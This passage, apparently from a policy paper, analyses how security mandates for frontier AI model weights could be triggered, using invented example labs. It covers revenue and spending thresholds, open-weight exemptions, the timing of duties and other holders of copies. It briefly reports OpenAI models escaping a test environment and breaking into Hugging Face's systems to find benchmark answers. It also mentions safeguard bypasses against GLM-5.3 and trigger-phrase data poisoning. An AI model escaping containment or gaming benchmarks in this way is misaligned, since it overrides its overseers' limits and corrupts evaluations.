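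Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the firms at the frontier to change more slowly than the models. They count five to ten such firms in the United States, and think legislators without technical training can follow a firm's spending more easily than its training methods. They are probably right about the firms, but the dollar threshold may become outdated sooner. If research budgets keep growing, a threshold that only the leading firms meet this year will include many of their followers a few years from now. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers would have to revise it, though less often than a compute threshold.

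An entity trigger can cover a developer without defining what counts as a new model. A law that applies to each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new, because developers constantly fine-tune and combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered firm to report on all its models at regular intervals, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not the result is called a new model. This works well for disclosure but helps a security mandate less, because someone still has to decide which weights need SL4. An inspector could correct a bad decision, though, since the firm would already be covered.

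They also raise a problem that compute thresholds handle badly. Suppose a covered model helps discover a much more efficient architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to cover the new model because a covered one helped invent it, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. They wouldn't have to decide this if the law covered the developer instead of individual models.

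Their best argument, for a security mandate, is that some secrets worth stealing aren't specific to any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method badly, and a foreign state could steal it and build its own models. Duties that apply only to certain models wouldn't prevent that. A legislature can't easily list the methods that need protection, since the list could reveal them. In the hypothetical case of the efficient lab, the methods that let it match last year's best model with 2×10^25 FLOP could be worth more to a rival than the model itself.

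Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Neither might justify much protection on its own, but a thief who stole both could combine them.

### Their trigger and its variants

The paper's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. It counts only spending on general models, those meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it would exclude the biology group whatever its budget.

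Including planned spending is a clear improvement on the state laws. California's test uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab whose revenue grows from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. With a test based on planned spending, a start-up that spent $200 million last year and has budgeted $1.2 billion for this year is covered before its first big training run.

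Ball and Ramakrishnan present the $1 billion figure as an illustration. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or accept either kind of spending. They also describe hybrid triggers. In one, a firm is covered once it has trained a single model using more than 10^26 FLOP, or at a computing cost of at least $100 million, but the duties then apply to its risky activities in general. In another, the firm must have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and spend a set amount each year. Ball and Ramakrishnan think hybrids are a sensible intermediate step but have some of the drawbacks of model-based triggers.

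The hybrid trigger that requires only one large model looks better for a security mandate than the pure version. The large model gives at least some evidence of what a thief could get, and the firm-wide duties also protect training methods and smaller models. But the hybrid would not cover a leading lab that never trains a model above the threshold.

### Splitting the firm, and other ways under the line

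The obvious way to evade an entity trigger is to split the company. A lab that spends $1.8 billion a year could move half its research into a new company, so that each spends $900 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this kind of evasion. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible. Bankruptcy courts can treat related companies as one, labour law has a test for when several employers are a single enterprise, and banking regulators look for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. This is convincing for a simple split, because a common-control rule counts the two halves together, which brings the total back to $1.8 billion.

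Accounting tricks are harder to deal with. Suppose a lab buys $3 billion of chips in one year and spreads the cost over five. Its accounts show $600 million a year, below a $1 billion threshold. Or a cloud company might give a start-up $1 billion of computing in exchange for shares, and the start-up could report that it spent nothing. A mandate could prevent both by counting the market value of all the computing a developer uses for research, whoever owns the chips and however the developer pays. The regulator could check that figure against data-centre records, whereas salaries and consultants' fees are harder to verify.

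### Small firms with dangerous models

A more serious objection, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. A small firm's model might then help someone make a biological weapon, and a trigger set at $1 billion would not cover that firm. They reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks and need their own regime, but they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

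They suggest that a separate set of rules could cover smaller firms building such models if there were only a manageable number of them, though they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They also recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack. That would reduce the harm from a stolen model but wouldn't make the model harder to steal.

Some legislators have noticed the same gap. SB 3261, another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. Legislators can wait for that risk to emerge before extending a disclosure law, but a security mandate needs to address it from the start.

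### What revenue has to do with theft

Revenue mostly measures whether a firm can pay. The Massachusetts Senate draft makes this fairly explicit, since it would have the attorney general review the definitions every year so that "large frontier developer" continues to mean a "well-resourced" one.

Revenue measures the risk from wide reliance on one AI system reasonably well, because it tends to grow with use. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, a single attack on it could cause failures across the economy, even if the model couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. Revenue is a poor guide to the harm from a model's theft, which doesn't depend on how many customers the model has.

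A developer's revenue gives some indication of how much it could lose if its model were stolen, since a thief could use the copy to compete for its customers. But a mandate is mainly meant to prevent harm to everyone else.

Using total revenue makes the connection even weaker. If a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales buys a small AI lab, the lab meets the $500 million threshold the following year without changing its model or its security. If the chain later sells the lab, the lab falls below the threshold again.

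Revenue isn't a very good measure even of ability to pay. A firm with $500 million in revenue would have to spend 40 per cent of it to cover the $200 million annual security bill in the earlier example, and it might already be losing money. The start-up has no revenue but spends $1.2 billion a year on research, so the same bill would equal about 17 per cent of its research budget. The start-up wouldn't welcome the expense, but it can clearly raise money.

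Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, is one company in this position. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product on sale. Under California's rules, a company like that could train a model above 10^26 operations and still have no duty to explain how it protects the weights. It's harder to tell whether a $1 billion spending test would cover it. If it spent $3 billion evenly over three years, it would spend $1 billion a year, exactly at the threshold, and a private company doesn't have to publish its research budget. AB 1's $100 million threshold would very probably cover it once it trained a frontier model.

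Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a firm is building, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Listed companies publish their revenue, while few companies publish how much they spend on frontier AI. The Massachusetts Senate draft calls for tests that a developer can apply before training and that others can verify. A spending trigger would need a reporting duty that starts well below the threshold, perhaps at half of it, so that the regulator could see which firms were close to reaching it.

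### Paying for security without an exemption

Instead of exempting firms that can't pay, a mandate could change who pays, how much the protection costs or when it is due.

Public money is the most direct way to protect models whose developers cannot afford the required security. A mandate could require each firm to spend up to 20 per cent of its research budget on that security, with the government paying the rest. The start-up's limit would be $240 million, so it would pay the full $200 million cost itself. The efficient lab, with a research budget of $150 million, would pay $30 million and the government $170 million. That is a large subsidy for one small lab, but if the protection prevents $300 million of expected harm a year, the public is better off paying than leaving the model exposed. The government would have to control the costs, since a firm spending public money has little reason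 to look for a cheaper design. A loan might be fairer for a lab that expects to have customers soon.

Massachusetts has considered something similar. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the state Senate's draft, would require outside evaluations of large developers' models. If the legislature appropriates the money, the attorney general would provide public funding or arrange pooled funding for the evaluators. Paying evaluators costs far less than rebuilding a data centre, but the amendment does separate the duty to be evaluated from the duty to pay for it.

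Shared facilities would reduce the total cost, because several labs could use the same buildings, networks and guards. If five small labs could share a $200 million site, each would pay $40 million. That's still more than a quarter of the efficient lab's research budget, so the lab might need a subsidy as well. Sharing would also put five targets in one place, and the labs would have to trust the operator to keep them separate. For a lab that would otherwise have ordinary commercial security, sharing is probably still worthwhile.

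A longer deadline helps a firm that needs time to build or raise money. The Massachusetts House amendment would give a newly qualifying developer at least 90 days before its first audit, and the Senate amendment would give it at least 180. Neither would be long enough to build SL4 storage. But each year of delay costs a net $100 million in the earlier example. A one-year extension might be acceptable for the start-up, which can raise the money, but it wouldn't help the efficient lab, which still couldn't pay a year later.

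Another approach is to require a minimum amount of spending, as California's SB 27 would for safety and security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Every lab could afford a minimum set as a share of its research budget, but stopping a state's hackers costs no less for a small lab. Ten per cent of the efficient lab's budget is $15 million, which might pay for good commercial security but not SL4.

If the efficient lab's model turns out to need SL4, the best arrangement for the lab is probably a shared site with a capped contribution. The start-up doesn't need financial help.

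### The start-up, the efficient lab and the large company

The table applies each test on its own, without the 10^26 condition that accompanies most of them in practice. The last row values chips at $2 an hour.

| Test | Start-up | Efficient lab | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million total revenue | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| $500 million AI revenue | Missed | Missed | Depends on the definition |
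| $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| $100 million a year on frontier AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered if its research counts as frontier |
| $100 million training run | Covered, at $280 million | Missed, at $28 million | Not covered, at $28 million |

The total revenue test does worst because it covers the large company, whose model isn't worth stealing, and misses the start-up, whose model is. In practice, the 10^26 condition would exempt the large company, but the test would still miss the start-up.

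The $1 billion research test classifies both of them correctly but misses the efficient lab. A spending threshold low enough to cover the lab would also cover the large company, which spends twice as much on AI research but has a worse model. The law could exclude the company's work as not being frontier research, but deciding that would mean looking at what its models can do.

All five tests cover the open-weight lab, assuming at least half of its $1 billion in revenue comes from AI. The tests would still cover the lab after it published its weights.

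## Open-weight models and the limits of protecting weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, securing its own copy no longer stops others from getting them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model on the hosting platform Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. The files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download them in about three and a half hours.

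AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer can't reverse the release of a model's weights, since anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The harm from a theft, *H* in the first section's rule, therefore falls to roughly zero for that model.

### What an open-weight developer still has to protect

An open-weight model's weights are as secret as a closed model's until the lab publishes them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, so a thief who copied the finished weights on the release date would have had them only 11 days early. Someone who copied a checkpoint during training might gain a lead of months. The loss would be worst if the lab then tested the model, found a dangerous ability and decided not to publish the weights.

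Some firms publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. A law that exempted "open-weight developers" would therefore exempt two of the leading closed labs. The law should instead exempt only the weights a firm has published.

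Developers of open-weight models also keep their training methods secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A rival can therefore download the current model without learning how to build the next one.

Tampering is a different problem, because it does more harm the more widely a model spreads. A saboteur could poison the training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and everyone who downloaded the model would get the flaw. The hosting platform is another weak point. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for benchmark answers. ComplexDiscovery's account gives no sign that they altered any weights, but a saboteur with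 similar access might try to.

A developer can cheaply protect against a swapped file by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that downloaders can check their copies. The hash doesn't help if the tampering happened before the developer computed it, so the training data and the training run need protection too. Much of SL4's expense comes from measures meant to stop data from leaving, which do little to stop someone from putting bad data in.

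### Exemptions tied to the best open model

Publishing a model's weights also reduces the incentive to steal closed models that are no better, and at least two sets of rules have taken this into account.

The EU's Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. On a literal reading, a closed model that is level with the best open one stays covered. For covered models, the duty lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. Publication ends the duty to protect against tampering as well as theft, so the commitment wouldn't cover the files on a hosting platform.

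The other is the US AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued in January 2025 (BIS, 2025). It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counted later fine-tuning towards the total, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. It was partly a security mandate, because one licence exception let firms from close allies keep such weights in other countries only if the facilities met set security guidelines. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the newsletter essay *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*.

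The diffusion rule did not control published weights. It also left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*). If the invented open-weight lab's model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, were the largest published, the rule would not cover a closed model trained with 1.5×10^26.

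*The open weight paradox*, a forum essay, argues that such exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". They did limit what it could achieve, but requiring a licence to export something that anyone can download would have achieved even less. The rule's main weakness was that it compared models by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, used 5.8×10^24 operations, and that xAI's closed Grok 4 used 5×10^26, though it labels the second figure speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi scores 148.2 and Grok 147.4, which is a tie given the uncertainty. The diffusion rule would still have controlled Grok 4, even though anyone could download an equally good model. And if xAI had released Grok 4's weights, every closed model trained with less compute would have become exempt, however much better it was.

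The European comparison is therefore the better template for a security mandate, because it is based on what models can do. It still leaves out some risks. A thief who copies a closed model that is no more capable than a freely available one can study its architecture, or search the weights for inputs that defeat the safeguards on the version customers use. Those risks are reasons to keep ordinary commercial security, but they would rarely justify SL4.

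### The gap in late 2026

How many models such an exemption would cover depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model.

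Other measures give longer gaps, especially for hacking.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026, average | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | almost 7 months |

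The task-length figure is Mozilla's, based on METR's data. The cyber index is Epoch AI's, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The last two rows come from AISI, which had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has broadly held since July, because the open model matched a closed one from June.

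The gap is probably longer than the general indices suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. All these comparisons also leave out closed labs' unreleased models.

### How long a closed model would stay covered

Suppose that a lab releases a new flagship model every four months, two months after it finishes training the model, and that open models overtake each flagship a fixed time after its release.

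| | Gap of six months | Gap of twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Covered after release | 6 months | 12 months |
| Covered after training ends | 8 months | 14 months |
| Flagships covered at any one time, on average | 2 | 3.5 |

The mandate would always cover a lab at the frontier, whichever gap is used, because the lab would always have a newer model to protect. The exemption would release the lab's older models, so it could keep them on ordinary servers and reserve its secure servers for the few models that need them. A developer that stays further behind the frontier than the gap would never have a covered model.

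The gap also affects how much harm a theft does. What the thief gains is mostly a head start, the time until an equally good model is free. If each month of that head start does harm *h*, and the gap is *g* months, then a theft *t* months after release does harm of

*h* × (*g* − *t*).

If the gap is six months and a theft does $1.67 billion of harm for each month of head start, a theft on release day does $10 billion of harm, as in the first section's example. In that example, protection was worth its cost when a theft would do more than about $6.7 billion of harm, which is four months of head start at this rate. Protection therefore pays for itself until two months after release, or until eight months after release if the gap is twelve months. Doubling the gap doubles the time a model stays covered but quadruples the harm expected from thefts after release, because the average theft does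 twice as much harm and there is twice as long to commit it.

This calculation is a simplification. A state that used a stolen model to speed up its own AI research would keep some of the benefit after the gap closed, and a lab that has built secure storage can't recover the money after two months. But the calculation still shows that a closed model is most valuable to steal before its release, when the head start is longest.

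### What should count as equal

Epoch AI's average gap depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, which gives a gap of four months. The gap is six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher. The EU's word "inferior" seems closer to the stricter test. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with the closed model Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 scored at least as high as Kimi. It therefore isn't inferior on that index and would still be covered.

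A more serious difficulty is that two models can perform equally well overall but very differently in one field. If models were compared on a general index, a closed model released five months ago would often be exempt despite being better at hacking than any model available to download. The Code doesn't define how to compare such models. However, a recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires readers to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which would be a good argument against exempting a model that is ahead in a dangerous field.

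A mandate could make this explicit by exempting a closed model only if, for each danger on the mandate's list, some open model does at least as well. Different open models could meet this condition for different dangers, because a thief can download several. But a danger that requires one system to combine several skills would need its own test. None of the gaps in the table concerns biology, so a regulator would have to measure the biology gap before exempting any model based on a general score.

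The tests should also reflect what an attacker could do with the open model, so evaluators should fine-tune it and remove its refusals before testing, and compare models at equal cost as well as equal token counts. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and the equivalent of $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 45 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Claude. Cheap attempts don't always make up for weaker capabilities, though. In AISI's long simulated attack, the same DeepSeek model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when it came out seven months earlier.

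### Publishing to escape the duty

If published weights are exempt, a firm can escape the mandate by publishing its weights. Suppose the invented efficient lab had to pay $200 million a year for SL4. Its revenue is only $80 million, so publishing the model would be much cheaper than complying, even if the lab lost every customer. A mandate meant to cut a 4 per cent yearly chance of theft would then have led the lab to give the model to everyone, including potential thieves.

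A large lab is less likely to publish its best model, because it would lose billions in sales, but it might publish an older one. Under an exemption tied to the best open model, publishing the older model would also exempt every closed model that is no better, including competitors' models.

Covering published weights like any others would remove this incentive, but developers would then pay to guard something already public. A law requiring developers to keep their weights secret would also amount to a ban on release. Lawmakers can avoid an accidental ban by prohibiting only unauthorised transfers, or by limiting the duty to unreleased weights, as California does.

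Whether to deliberately restrict the release of open weights is a separate and contested question. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI and Google soon signed too, and the letter had 77 signatories within days. The signatories argued that open weights let more people take part in AI, keep customers from depending on a single supplier and give defenders the same kind of tools that attackers have. ComplexDiscovery notes that many signatories also have money at stake; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run these models. AISI, which has no such stake, also lists benefits, such as private hosting and safety research that requires access to the weights.

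The two sides disagree most about defence. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the July break-in because leading American closed models would not process the forensic data. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks open systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, arguing that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

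Recent evidence partly supports both. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but they accept that the same abilities help defenders. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, for about $1,000 each. The attacker has an advantage until the update arrives, whatever model the defender uses.

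Many researchers and officials would judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what is already available. Bommasani and colleagues proposed this in a 2023 policy brief. They found little evidence of added danger and cautioned against blanket restrictions. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 US government report, also recommended monitoring the risks without immediately restricting release. In reply to the industry letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never advocated a ban. He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation.

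A marginal-risk test suits a security mandate because, like the exemption for closed models, it compares a model with what is already freely available. If the model adds little, there is little reason to guard it or prevent its release. But if each release is only slightly better than the last, every one may pass the test, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring approval for any release above a fixed level of danger.

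The mandate could sensibly stop covering weights once they are public, with a separate review to decide whether a firm may publish a covered model. Without that review, the exemption gives firms an incentive to publish the models that most need protection.

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that the US government's voluntary review exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering adding them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models. That aim is understandable, but a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after releasing them.

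### Developers abroad

An American mandate can't require Moonshot or Z.ai to protect a model before release, or stop them from publishing it. The diffusion rule did extend to weights that foreign firms trained on chips under US export control, but it exempted published weights, so it would not have prevented the release of Kimi K3.

The availability of Chinese open models limits what the US could gain by discouraging its own firms from publishing weights. The best American open model in early December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, a thief could still have downloaded Kimi, the better model. An exemption should therefore count open models from every country. If it counted only American ones, closed models would stay covered for about three months longer, even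 though anyone could already download a Chinese model that was at least as good.

The gap between open and closed models could widen if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if closed labs better protected their outputs from distillation. A White House official has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable, which Moonshot denies. If the gap widened, an exemption based on the best open model would keep closed models covered for longer without any change to the law.

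### The open-weight lab, the start-up and the efficient lab

The table applies four possible rules to the invented open-weight lab.

| Rule | Published model | Next model, in training | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption for open weights | Covered, with no benefit | Covered | Covered |
| Exemption for firms that publish | Exempt | Missed | Missed |
| Exemption for published weights | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
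| Duty to keep all weights secret | Release banned | Covered | Covered |

The third rule is the best of these. How much security the next model needs depends on how soon the lab will publish it. If the lab publishes two months after training ends, a theft in that period gives the thief a head start of at most two months. At the earlier rate, that is about $3.3 billion of harm, which is too little to justify SL4. But the lab might delay publication or decide against it, and a regulator can't rely on a promise. Until the lab publishes, the mandate should treat the model like an equally capable closed one.

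The lab's release also affects the start-up, whose first model used the same 2×10^26 operations. If tests showed that the two models were equally capable in every dangerous field, the start-up's weights would no longer justify SL4 protection, though those of its next model might. Read literally, neither the European exemption nor the diffusion rule's would cover the start-up, because its model only matches the published one. A mandate should exempt models that are "no better than" a published model, rather than those "inferior to" it.

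The efficient lab's model matches the best models of a year ago, and open models trail the best by at most seven months on any of the late-2026 measures. A thief could therefore almost certainly download something better than the lab's model. The lab would be exempt, and would have no reason to publish its model just to avoid the cost of compliance. The one doubt is biology, where regulators would need to test the lab's model against the best open ones before exempting it.

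## When obligations begin and who else holds the weights

A trigger determines which models a security mandate covers. The law must also define when the duty starts and ends, and who owes it, because several companies may hold copies of the same weights.

### From planned run to archive

While the invented large lab plans the training run for its flagship model, a thief could steal methods and code but no weights. Once training starts, the lab saves checkpoints, and from then on a thief could steal weights until someone deletes the last copy. After training, the lab's own staff may use the model for months before customers can. Release puts copies in more data centres, and the lab may fine-tune the model into several versions. When the lab stops selling the model, it will probably archive the weights.

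| Stage | What a thief could take | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Methods and code | Not yet covered | Notice to the Commission |
| Training | Checkpoints | Covered | Covered, on the Commission's reading |
| Internal use | Finished weights | Covered | Disputed |
| On sale | Finished weights, in more places | Unclear | Covered |
| Lab's fine-tuned versions | Nearly everything in the original | Covered if unreleased | Covered as the same model |
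| Withdrawn | Archived weights | Unclear | Covered until deleted |

California's position after release is unclear because SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, does not define "unreleased" weights.

Whether the EU AI Act's security obligations apply before a model's release depends on how one reads the Act. It calls for adequate cybersecurity along the entire model lifecycle, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define that lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to the model. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market.

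Internal use is even harder to classify. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* says the duties do not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. A model that writes code for the lab's commercial products is arguably covered either way, but one used only to help develop the lab's next model may not be, even though a rival state would probably want a model used that way most.

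### Why release is too late

Suppose the flagship takes 100 days to train and goes on sale two months later. A security duty that begins on the day of sale leaves the weights without mandated protection for more than five months. A theft also does the most harm during those months. At the previous section's rate, the harm is about $13.3 billion on the day training ends, compared with $10 billion on release day.

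Release also isn't always a single event. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, describes Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Under a trigger tied to sale, lawyers would have to decide whether giving such a model to a few selected partners counts as a sale. Under the same trigger, a lab that never released the model would have no duty to protect it.

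A security mandate can easily fail to cover models that are still in training. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which five senators introduced in December 2024, would have told CISA to set standards for safeguarding weights and required developers to follow them. Its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", but the model must also be "accessible to users in the United States". A half-trained model normally has no users, so unless the lab's own employees count, the security duty would have started at release.

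Other duties can reasonably begin at release. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and restrictions by the time they deploy it, which is when customers need to know them.

### Starting the clock earlier

SB 53 begins much sooner. It covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Because intention counts, a developer can't wait until its run passes 10^26 operations to comply. But the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. On a very literal reading, a checkpoint saved halfway to the threshold contains no "model weights". A court would probably reject that reading, since it would mean nobody could initiate the training of a frontier model, but a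 security mandate should name checkpoints explicitly.

The EU requires notice even earlier. A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after learning that a model will meet the 10^25 threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the large run starts, since they have to allocate the chips by then. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. If a provider contests the classification in its notice, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

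Notice alone does not protect model weights. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, has the strictest American wording on timing. It would have required developers to put reasonable technical and physical protections in place before they began training a covered model. Those protections would have had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are well-resourced attackers such as state hacking groups. This is the right starting point for a mandate because protections would be in place before the first checkpoint exists.

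An obligation that applies "before beginning to train" still leaves a gap when plans change. A developer might plan a run of 9×10^25 operations, like the results and decide to continue past 10^26, when training has already begun. A mandate could deal with this by prohibiting the developer from training past the threshold until the protection is ready. The developer could save a checkpoint just below the threshold and wait.

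### Security takes longer to build than a model

The wait could be long. There seems to be no published estimate of how long a private lab would need to reach SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations. The nearest figures, given earlier, are for SL5. The first push of Nevo's national programme would take two to three years, and the Task Force's six-month target depends on preparation that would run until 2028 or 2029.

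Suppose, for illustration, that SL4 storage takes 18 months to build, and that a lab begins building it when it commits to its first covered run, six months before training starts. If training lasts four months and release follows two months later, the storage is ready 12 months after training starts, which is six months after release. If open models are six months behind, anyone can download an equally good model by then. The lab would have spent the money without protecting its first covered model while it was worth protecting.

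So even the EU's early notice comes too late for SL4. California will have a similar problem if it builds a stronger duty on SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a person can tell before starting to train or deploy a model that the law will cover them. That is enough warning to write a document, but a firm that has to build SL4 storage needs perhaps a year and a half's notice.

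One response is to make firms register training runs they expect to start within two years and begin building secure data centres for them at once. But nobody plans that far ahead with much accuracy. A start-up might pay for a secure data centre and then fail to raise the money for its run, or find a method that needs a tenth of the compute.

A ban on starting a covered run without the required protection avoids this, because the regulator doesn't have to judge anyone's forecast. Firms that expect to train a covered model would have a reason to prepare early. But the ban could delay an unprepared newcomer by a year. The invented start-up would have to keep paying for much of its research, which costs $100 million a month, while it waited. Established labs with finished facilities would benefit from the delay, so they might support the rule for the wrong reasons.

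The mandate would therefore need a transition period about as long as the construction takes, and some secure computing that newcomers can rent. SL3 would be a sensible interim requirement, since a firm can introduce much of it without a new building.

### Everyone else with a copy

A lab is rarely the only organization that holds its weights. It may train on a cloud company's chips, and other firms may host the finished model for their customers. Some outside evaluators may need a copy of the weights to test the model properly, and a bank or government department may pay to run it on its own machines.

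Each additional copy gives thieves another place to try. In the first section's example, the mandated security cut the yearly chance of theft from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If five companies hold the same weights, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of theft, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 per cent. If only the lab and one host hold the weights, and the lab meets the standard but the host stays at 4 per cent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.96, or about 5 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 4 per cent chance when one lab held the weights with no mandate.

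Most frontier AI laws don't cover organizations other than developers that hold the weights. CSIS finds that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors. The Senate bill also covered compute providers.

| Law or bill | Developer's duty to guard weights | Cloud company's duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it | None |
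| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity | None directly |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable protection for copies it controls | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut them down |
| U.S. Senate bill (not enacted) | Follow CISA's standards | Identify foreign customers and report suspicious ones |

Neither of the broader bills would have required a cloud company to protect its customers' weights. Their purpose was to identify who was training large models. SB 1047's rules would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, and a first violation would have cost the operator at most $50,000. The Senate bill would also have required owners of very large data centres to report the centres' locations.

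Both bills set their cluster size threshold at 10^20 operations a second, which was probably too high even for this purpose. At the efficiency assumed in earlier sections, about 14,500 H100 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 200 days. Their combined rated speed is about 3×10^19 operations a second, less than a third of the threshold. A developer willing to train for that long could therefore have produced a covered model on a cluster too small to fall under either bill.

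Identifying customers can still reveal a run that a developer hasn't declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for cloud companies to set warnings that trigger when a customer's total chip-hours reach certain fractions of a legal threshold. But each company sees only its own records, so a customer could avoid the warnings by dividing the work among several companies.

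### Who should answer for a copy

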